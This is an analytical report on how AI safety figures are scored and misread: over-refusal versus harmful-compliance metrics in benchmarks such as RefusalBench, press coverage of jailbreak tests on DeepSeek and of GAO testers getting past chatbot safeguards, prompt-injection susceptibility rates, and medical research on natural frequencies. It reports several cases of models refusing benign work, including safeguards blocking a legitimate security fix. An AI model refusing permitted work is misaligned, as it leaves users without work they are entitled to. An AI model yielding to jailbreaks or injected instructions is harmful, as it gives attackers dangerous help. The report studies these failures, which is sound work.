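The open model scores higher with equal weights, but the careful model overtakes it when refusals get more than about 65% of the weight. HiveTrace, which ranks programs that screen requests, uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average that is pulled toward the lower of the two figures. Under it, a program that refuses everything scores zero. An average with 75% of the weight on refusals would give the same program 75 points, ahead of a model that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 85% of harmless ones (73.8 points).

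Even plain accuracy gives different weights to refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones, depending on how many prompts of each kind a test contains. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so safe prompts account for 56% of the accuracy score. Röttger and colleagues chose those numbers to build a useful test, and the split doesn't reflect a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other.

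None of the scores in the table accounts for how common harmful requests are, so the value judgment in choosing a weight is hard to see. In a million requests with 1,000 harmful ones, the careful model would stop 90 more harmful requests than the open model but refuse 169,830 more harmless ones. That is 1,887 more harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one stopped.

With equal weights, stopping one harmful request counts as much as avoiding 999 wrongful refusals at this base rate, so the open model scores higher. With a 75% weight on refusals, it counts as much as avoiding 2,997, so the careful model scores higher. On a balanced test set, the same weights would make those numbers only one and three. Few people who choose a model by its score would realize they had accepted such a trade-off, and someone comparing homework helpers might want a very different one from someone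 worried about biological weapons.

### RefusalBench

For biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses Youden's J, a score that medical researchers also use to judge diagnostic tests. It is the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. J ranks models in the same order as an equally weighted average of the share of dangerous prompts refused and the share of benign prompts not refused.

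The benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target protein changes. The benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity warning, the borderline prompt concerns a serious pathogen, and the "dual-use" prompt concerns a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. If a model refuses only the dual-use prompt, the target must have caused the refusal. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran each of the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models, and three other language models graded nearly all the answers. The researchers also wrote 15 control prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, which any well-designed model should refuse.

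The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
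| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Weidener and colleagues are right that a plain refusal rate misranks models. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts, so it would look safest in a ranking by refusal rate, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 points, all of it from benign and borderline prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use one. The refusal rate alone would make this look like extra caution, but a combined score shows that it was a change for the worse.

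However, J weights both errors equally, and this affects which model ranks first. Opus 4.5 would overtake Grok if refusing dual-use prompts had more than about 62% of the weight. The choice of "dangerous" prompts matters even more. Replacing the dual-use prompts with the control prompts moves Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from eighth to second among the 19 models and GPT-5.4 Mini from fifth to 16th. The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts, but the online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the control prompts and labels that version the paper's headline metric.

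Neither choice is obviously better. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so a model that helps with one may be doing the right thing, yet J counts the answer as a failure. Refusing the control prompts is clearly right, but there are only 15 of them, and a model could pass by recognizing openly harmful wording. J also treats partial help the same as a full answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave hedged or incomplete help in 64% of its dual-use answers, and the study did not assess whether the content of those answers was dangerous.

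The paper is also inconsistent about what it counts as a refusal. Its methods section describes the main measure as direct refusals plus answers with no real content, but the results count direct refusals plus evasive ones. Under the first definition, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 31.0% instead of 42.1%.

The leaderboard has since added newer models, with a partly different set of graders. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts, fewer than Opus 4.7 but more than Opus 4.5. The nine models listed as reliably refusing the control prompts refused between 3% and 91% of the benign ones. A buyer who saw only that all nine passed the safety check wouldn't know how often each one refuses benign prompts, and frequent refusals could stop a research project.

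Even the winning score, Grok 4.20's J of 0.787, is little help in judging whether a particular refusal was of a risky request, because that also depends on how common risky requests are. If half of all protein-design requests were as risky as the dual-use prompts and the rest were benign, about 96% of Grok 4.20's refusals would be of risky requests. If only one request in 1,000 were that risky, the figure would be under 3%, although J would be the same.

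## How misread figures enter press and policy debate

Most people see AI safety figures in a headline or a speech, after a journalist or an official has turned a test result into a claim. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the reported numbers were mostly accurate, but people drew mistaken conclusions from them about causes, about a whole country's models, or about how often something happens.

### A million people a week

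*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This figure has the same problems as a refusal rate, because the events are rare and the detectors are imperfect. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. TechCrunch's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025) did this multiplication correctly.

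Some outlets made OpenAI's estimate sound more exact or larger than it was. Dataconomy (2025) changed "around 0.15%" to "precisely 0.15 percent", and heise online's *ChatGPT* began with "Millions of people worldwide". The Decoder kept OpenAI's warnings that the numbers were rough and that its risk categories overlapped.

OpenAI had also warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably. In a footnote, it compared its detector to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A hypothetical detector shows how much this could matter:

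| Hypothetical week | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really show signs of suicidal planning | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Show no such signs | 799,200,000 | about 560,000 |
| All | 800,000,000 | about 1,200,000 (0.15%) |

This detector catches 80% of the people it should flag and wrongly flags only 0.07% of everyone else, but nearly half of its flags are wrong, and the true number of people is a third lower than the number flagged. A detector that missed more people could make the published figure too low. OpenAI doesn't say whether its estimate corrects for either error.

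The weekly figure also can't be scaled up to a year. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives about 62 million, which is the yearly number of people only if nobody appears in more than one week. If the same people return every week, the yearly figure is still 1.2 million.

Some readers may have inferred from these articles that ChatGPT had made a million people suicidal, though none of the articles claimed this. The Australian Psychological Society gave OpenAI's figures just after reporting a family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. A reader could easily take the 1.2 million as a count of people the chatbot had harmed.

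OpenAI's estimate can't support that conclusion. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are in crisis, and some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are already thinking about suicide. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, and it is no evidence about the family's allegation, which depends on what happened in one teenager's conversations.

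OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, choosing ones in which its models were likely to fail. The model behaved as intended in 91% of them. Another mistake would be to apply the other 9% to 1.2 million people and conclude that about 108,000 a week got a bad response. The real number could be far lower. OpenAI also estimated that bad responses in real conversations had fallen by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before the change, so outsiders can't work out how many people still receive one.

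### From DeepSeek to "foreign AI"

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. NIST announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. GovConExec reports that DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the US models, presumably for different models or sets of requests.

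US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes another reaction, that Chinese models "are easier to subvert".

CAISI's figures support the narrow conclusion that, under the jailbreaks it tried, these DeepSeek models gave harmful help much more often than these US models did. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to chance, even if CAISI used only a few dozen requests.

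But three models from one company are weak evidence about Chinese models in general, and even weaker evidence about all foreign models. Later tests show how much developers in the same country can differ. Among US models, FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every biology prompt that Weidener and colleagues gave it, including the harmless ones.

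CAISI may also have tested the models under different conditions. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' online services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those weights. CAISI probably tested DeepSeek's models without any filters that an online service might add, while some of the US models may have had such filters. If so, the results would be a good guide for a company that downloads DeepSeek's models, but a poorer one for users of DeepSeek's own app.

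The jailbreak rate of a downloadable model matters less than it seems when the user is a determined criminal, because people can alter the model's weights to remove its refusals. This applies to both DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four US models.

A different result from the same evaluation is more relevant to Lutnick's argument about relying on foreign AI. Axios reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. A business that lets an AI agent read its email would have good reason to worry about this, even if none of its staff ever tried a jailbreak. But the ratio doesn't show how often the models followed such instructions. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. It is also easy to confuse with the jailbreak result, because those rates, 94% and 8%, also differ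 by a factor of about 12.

An earlier figure for DeepSeek sounded even more conclusive. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and that all 50 worked. The researchers called this a 100% attack success rate and contrasted it with other leading models, which showed "at least partial" resistance. That result is strong evidence that R1's safeguards were weak against prompts of this kind. But a model that blocked only two of the 50 would also have shown partial resistance, so readers need the other models' rates to know how unusual DeepSeek was.

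### Four covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on November 18. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" in planning an attack. Each chatbot's safeguards intervened at some point, but GAO's testers got around them. GAO then checked with experts that the plans could work.

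Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO study, responded that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that the safeguards had failed to prevent investigators from developing detailed plans. Both statements are fair as claims that this can happen, but neither GAO's tests nor the news reports show how often it would.

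ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains that GAO assigned each chatbot at random to one of two attack scenarios and ran the experiment once. Four successes in four tests do not establish a 100% success rate. If the tests were independent and equally hard, a true rate as low as 47% would still produce four successes 5% of the time. By the same standard, one success in one test of a single chatbot is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%.

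Those limits apply only to testers like GAO's working on the same scenarios. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Readers can't use the tests to rank the chatbots either, because GAO ran each one only once, used two different scenarios and withheld the names. All four companies say they have since improved their products.

One company gave a very different count, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). In a discussion of more than 300 of GAO's prompts, the company's representatives said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, replied that GAO still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

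The company counted prompts, while Walsh counted goals. But that doesn't explain why the company's three groups seem to cover all the prompts, leaving no room for harmful answers. There may have been so few harmful answers that rounding hid them, since three in 300 would be only 1%. Or the company may have classed some answers as benign that GAO considered part of an attack plan. Either way, a reader who saw only the company's breakdown would think the safeguards had held.

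GAO also didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second group of testers doing the same task without AI.

Walsh told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk. GAO's tests support the claim that it can be dangerous, but they can't show on their own that the risk is growing, because GAO tested the chatbots in only one period. A year earlier, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on malicious use had concluded that no current generative AI system was immune. The new study adds plans that experts judged workable, but it doesn't show that the risk has grown since then.

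### Screenshots after the Fable 5 launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mowshowitz describes users posting screenshots of "deeply unnecessary downgrades", in which a harmless question had sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Screenshots, like other complaints, can't show how often this happens.

People also misread Anthropic's official average. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* combined one scientist's bug report about a greeting with Anthropic's average for all interruptions. Anthropic had published no rate for greetings. Even Mowshowitz, a close reader of system cards, wrote that the safeguards fire about 5% of the time on a user's "natural set of queries". That treats the share of sessions interrupted as the share of requests interrupted, and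 the share of requests would normally be much smaller.

Some of the complaints were better founded than readers would guess from the average. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist's screenshot was typical for biologists, though not for most users. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune.

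Users who ran long automated jobs had another reasonable complaint. The developer cozypet pointed out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one session may contain hundreds of steps, each of which could set off a classifier. If each step had an independent 0.2% chance of a classifier error, a 300-step job would have about a 45% chance of being interrupted. But cozypet makes a mistake when comparing two kinds of work that are both interrupted in 5% of sessions. The longer jobs would then have fewer interruptions per step, although each interruption might ruin more work.

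A screenshot may also leave out whatever triggered the safeguard. Anthropic says its classifiers for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. If Fable 5's classifiers worked the same way, something other than the harmless message on the screen might have triggered them. The user would still have been right that the system had interrupted harmless work, unless the material outside the screenshot was itself risky.

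Users also distrusted Anthropic's estimate that its hidden safeguard against building frontier models would affect 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim that the real figure must be much higher. They could neither measure it themselves nor check Anthropic's number, because the safeguard was designed to be invisible. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden safeguard can do more damage through suspicion than it does directly, since many people who never trigger it will still wonder whether it has weakened their answers. On this view, a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would be less disruptive.

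Complaints about blocked requests continued after the launch. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. The engineer fixed the problem with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and accused Anthropic of making the world less safe. This one case is good evidence that safeguards can drive legitimate security work to other models. To know whether they make the world less safe overall, someone would also have to count the attacks they prevent.

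### One jailbreak and an 18-day shutdown

The clearest effect on policy came from a jailbreak finding that involved no percentage. On June 12, 2026, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

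Anthropic says the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The company tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects to recalling a widely used model over "a narrow potential jailbreak" and argues that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

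Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, and the government's side is hard to assess because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, the government had not published the order. Officials may have mistaken a narrow jailbreak for a general one, or they may have had other reasons for concern. A jailbreak finding had a documented effect on policy, but a misreading of it is only a plausible cause.

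After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is also easy to misread, because it covers one known technique, not jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so ordinary programmers bore part of the burden of the government's intervention.

Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

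- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A success rate would help mainly with the effort criterion, because a jailbreak that needs many retries is harder to use. A jailbreak that works every time could still be minor if it only provided help that weaker models already give.

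On August 3, five senators sent the administration a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) asking how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable weaknesses and from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They worried that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove one. The senators also wrote that a company hacked by OpenAI's models during a test had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because US models refused too much of the work. If so, over-refusal itself changed the company's choice of model, without anyone misreading a rate.

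### What the law asks developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak rate for biological weapons might therefore belong in the report, but the act doesn't require an over-refusal rate or an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

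The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator might be able to use this ban against a company that presented an accurate jailbreak rate in a misleading way, but the case would be hard to prove.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send detailed reports on their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. Under the code, developers should also evaluate models rigorously and consider whether the results hold outside the test.

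Neither the California act nor the EU code sets a format for refusal or jailbreak rates. Developers can choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader and the denominator, so two companies can comply and still publish rates that nobody can compare.

Safety figures could matter more under bills now before the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

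Suppose a regulator refused to approve any model with a jailbreak success rate above 2%. A model that gave harmful help in 1% of independent tries would pass if the test allowed one try per goal, but would fail with a rate of about 10% if the test allowed ten. A limit on harmful help alone would also favor models that refuse nearly everything. Whether a company may sell its product could therefore depend on details that press reports usually leave out, such as the number of tries allowed.

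### Effects on opinion, and when alarm is justified

Public reaction to Fable 5's safeguards led Anthropic to make the hidden safeguard visible within 48 hours. Lutnick and Hassan used test results to argue for policies. It is much harder to know whether misread figures changed public beliefs, or whether officials would have decided differently with a clearer explanation.

Headlines and speeches aren't enough to establish whether the wording of a figure changes what people conclude or decide. Researchers would need to show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same result, such as "0.15% of weekly users" and "over a million people", and then ask what they had concluded about risk and cause. To measure the effect on decisions, they could ask officials or buyers to choose a policy or a product after reading each version. Such an effect is plausible, since many British women stopped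 taking the contraceptive pill in 1995 after a warning that some brands doubled the risk of blood clots.

Someone who misreads a figure can still be right to worry. If only 640,000 of the people OpenAI's detector flagged each week really showed signs of suicidal planning, as in the hypothetical example, ChatGPT's responses to them would matter a lot, whatever had caused their distress. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, which alone is a good reason to check the quality of that advice.

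The same is true of GAO's attack plans. If a single success could kill many people, Congress doesn't need to know the exact success rate before it acts. There is also evidence from outside the tests. ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

A misreading can lead people to the wrong remedy even when their alarm is justified. Someone who thinks ChatGPT caused 1.2 million crises might want it to end every conversation about suicide, which could cut off people who had turned to it for help. If the main problem is poor responses, better responses and referrals would make more sense. Someone who believed Fable 5 blocked greetings in 5% of sessions would have asked Anthropic to fix a bug, when biologists needed the company to change which subjects it blocked.

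## How people misread medical test results, and what helps

For decades, medical researchers have given people the same test result in different formats and compared their conclusions. Usually, participants are told that a patient tested positive and asked how likely the patient is to be ill, a task that closely resembles judging a refused request.

### The mammography problem

The standard example is breast cancer screening. Gigerenzer, in *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), first presents it as conditional probabilities, which hold only if something else is true:

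- The probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%.
- If she has it, she has a 90% chance of testing positive.
- If she doesn't have it, she still has a 9% chance of testing positive.

Gigerenzer, a psychologist, asked 160 gynecologists at the start of a training session how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The correct answer is about 9%, but 60% said 80% to 90%, and 19% said 1%. The first group had probably confused the test's sensitivity with its predictive value. The second group gave the base rate, as if a positive result made no difference.

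The other format uses natural frequencies, which are counts that follow one population through its branches:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
- Nine of those 10 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without breast cancer, about 89 also test positive.

So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer. Both formats contain the same information, but the second leaves readers less to calculate.

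| Step | With probabilities | With natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and positive | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 9 (given) |
| Well and positive | 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 | 89 (given) |
| All positive | 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981 | 9 + 89 = 98 |
| Predictive value | 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 = 9.2% | 9 ÷ 98 = 9.2% |

The 90% and the 9% are shares of two groups of very different sizes, 10 women and 990. The percentages don't show that difference because each group counts as 100%, so the reader has to multiply to account for the base rate. With natural frequencies, the writer has already done the multiplying, and the four counts (9, 1, 89 and 901) add up to the original 1,000 women.

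Replacing percentages with counts is not enough. "90 of every 100 women with cancer and 9 of every 100 without" still presents the two groups as if they were the same size, so the reader has to do the same multiplication as before.

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives a real example of how much the base rate matters. Germany's public health institute considered a rapid Covid test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If five people in 10,000 are infected, about four of the 204 positive results are correct, or 2%. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, 800 of the 980 positive results are correct, or 82%. In the same way, the chance that a refused request was harmful depends on the share of all requests that are harmful.

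Hefter and colleagues also gave eight problems of this kind, all in percentages, to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, though specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. The researchers see signs of firmly held misconceptions because the average score, which combines correctness with confidence, was negative. But a group that is mostly wrong can get a negative score without being very sure of its answers. On the hardest problem, the average confidence behind wrong answers can't have been much above 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, which suggests that many of those who got it wrong knew they were guessing.

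### How much the format helps

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to estimate the predictive values of four diagnostic tests. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies.

Later studies found smaller gains on average. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented early results of a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The final version, published in 2017, covers 35 articles. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis found an average of 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

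That is a sixfold improvement, but 76 people in 100 still get the answer wrong, so publishing natural frequencies will not be enough for most readers to work out the predictive value.

McDowell and Jacobs found that the advantage of natural frequencies shrank when both formats came with a diagram. It also shrank when both used a short version of the problem, which gives only how many people tested positive and how many of them are ill. This fits the idea that natural frequencies help mainly by reducing calculation, since the short version already requires less of it.

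### Why most people still fail

To find out what people do wrong with natural frequencies, Weber and colleagues asked 180 German university students to write down their calculations. More than 80% of the students were training to teach mathematics. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the people who are not addicted. Therefore, 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

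Across this problem and a second one about drunk drivers, students who received natural frequencies turned them back into probabilities almost half the time (49%). Only 18% of those who received probabilities converted them into frequencies. The method they chose went along with a large difference in accuracy on the heroin problem:

| Format of the problem | Correct when calculating with frequencies | Correct when calculating with probabilities |
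|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
| Probabilities | 53% | 13% |

Weber and colleagues blame habit. German schools teach probability calculations for years, and people tend to stay with a method they know even when an easier one is available. But the students chose their own method, so those who used frequencies may already have understood the problem better.

The format also mattered much less in the drunk-driver problem, where 22% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 19% with probabilities. The more awkward numbers in that problem (55 out of 555) may be part of the reason.

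Skill with numbers matters too. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave both formats to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. The format may therefore do little for the readers who struggle most.

### A dispute over scoring

A 2009 study by Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger was more encouraging. They tested members of the general public, including older people and people with weak number skills, and about half gave accurate answers when given natural frequencies. But they counted any answer below 5% as accurate, although the correct answers were about 1%.

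Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016), in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results*, repeated the experiment with 160 online volunteers in the United States. One problem was about a test for diabetes and the other about a prenatal test for Down syndrome. In the Down syndrome problem, 15 out of 10,000 cases are affected. Of those 15, 12 test positive, but so do 799 of the unaffected cases. The chance that a case testing positive is affected is therefore 12 out of 811, or about 1.5%.

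The share of correct answers depended almost entirely on the scoring rule:

| Answers counted as correct | Down syndrome, natural frequencies | Down syndrome, percentages | Diabetes, natural frequencies | Diabetes, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below 5% | 62% | 15% | 60% | 17% |
| Within a tenth of the right answer | 7% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly right | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

With natural frequencies, 28% of the volunteers gave the base rate as their answer. In the Down syndrome problem, the loose rule counted that answer, "15 out of 10,000", as correct even though it was about a tenth of the true figure.

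A second experiment, with 104 new volunteers, used a much more accurate test. All 15 affected cases tested positive, as did 10 others, so a positive result was right 15 times out of 25, or 60%. A slightly larger share of volunteers gave the exact answer with natural frequencies than with percentages (16% against 6%), but the gap could be due to chance. Only 20% of those who saw natural frequencies put the probability above one half, compared with 71% of those who saw percentages. As before, many (44%) repeated the base rate. This mistake was more serious than in the first experiment, because a parent who made it would dismiss a warning that was more likely right than wrong.

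McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied in 2018. Galesic and Gigerenzer were defending their own earlier study, but their main objection is a good one. Checking only whether an answer falls above or below 50% gives credit to people who confuse the test's sensitivity with its predictive value. The researchers applied the same check to 21 other problems, and in 19 of them it did not support Pighin and colleagues' conclusion. They also found that people's answers were closer to the correct one with natural frequencies.

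Pighin and colleagues' own data support the objection. In the percentage group, 37% of the volunteers subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity, which gives 99.9%, and another 6% gave the sensitivity itself. These two mistakes account for 43 of the 71 percentage points, and correct answers account for only six. So both sides had used a scoring rule that accepted answers reached by wrong reasoning if they fell in the right range.

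Despite this dispute, natural frequencies still have a general advantage. The meta-analysis supports this, and even the strictest scores in the 2016 experiments slightly favor them. But the claim that half the public can use them to find a predictive value does not hold, because an answer can be closer to the truth and still be wrong. Pighin and colleagues' warning holds in a narrower form. People who see natural frequencies often focus on the base rate, which misleads them most when a condition is rare but the test is accurate enough that most positive results are correct.

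They also object that natural frequencies describe a group, while patients want to know about their own case. This matters less for officials and buyers, who usually need to know about a group.

An earlier paper, *Improving Public Interpretation of Probabilistic Test Results* by Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, suggests a way around the difficulty. In its experiment, women interested in prenatal testing misjudged the probability that a fetus had an anomaly, but correctly divided the cases into those for and against it, whatever their skill with numbers. A writer could do this division for readers: "Of 25 positive results, 15 are right and 10 are wrong." The experiments in the dispute tested whether people could calculate the answer, so they can't show how well people understand it when it is given to them.

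### Natural frequencies and plain counts

In 2011, two publications seemed to contradict each other about natural frequencies. A review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. A randomized trial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they were not the best format for presenting a treatment's benefits and harms.

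Gigerenzer, who introduced the term "natural frequencies" with Hoffrage in the 1990s, argues that the trial did not test them. A natural frequency counts cases where two things are both true, such as women who have cancer and test positive. The trial compared simple percentages, such as 2% of patients getting diarrhea from a drug, with simple counts, such as 20 in every 1,000. Neither version requires the reader to combine a base rate with two error rates, so changing the format saves no calculation.

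This resolves most of the contradiction. Natural frequencies are meant for working out a predictive value, and the evidence for them doesn't show that "20 in 1,000" is clearer than "2%" when a reader only needs to know how often a side effect occurs. Evidence on that has to come from trials of treatment information, including fact boxes and icon arrays. But Gigerenzer's distinction doesn't explain the results of Pighin and colleagues, because they used true natural frequencies and the same problems as the 2009 study.

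### Trees, tutorials and practice

A frequency tree sets out the counts as branches. For the mammography problem it looks like this:

- 1,000 women
  - 10 with breast cancer
    - 9 test positive
    - 1 tests negative
  - 990 without breast cancer
    - 89 test positive
    - 901 test negative

Anyone can draw a tree diagram with pencil and paper, and the two numbers that matter are easy to find in it. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) reports that natural frequencies and tree diagrams made medical students faster and more accurate.

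Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, taught 577 final-year medical students in Germany to draw such trees. The training took an hour. Before and after it, the students answered two non-medical questions, one in each format:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question in probabilities | 36% correct | 64% correct |
| Question in natural frequencies | 68% correct | 89% correct |

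Giving untrained students natural frequencies worked about as well as training them to convert probabilities, and doing both worked best. That is useful for anyone who publishes test results, because changing a document is much easier than training its readers. But the researchers acknowledge that the question in natural frequencies may have been easier in other ways. The study also had no untrained control group, and the students saw the same two questions twice.

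A randomized trial was less favorable to tree training. In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) assigned 231 South Korean medical students to one of two 15-minute videos, one teaching frequency trees and the other the conditional probability formula. All the test problems gave their numbers as probabilities, so the students in the tree group had to convert them to frequencies themselves.

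| Average share correct | Tree video | Formula video |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 69% | 69% |
| Straight after | 87% | 86% |
| One month later | 72% | 68% |

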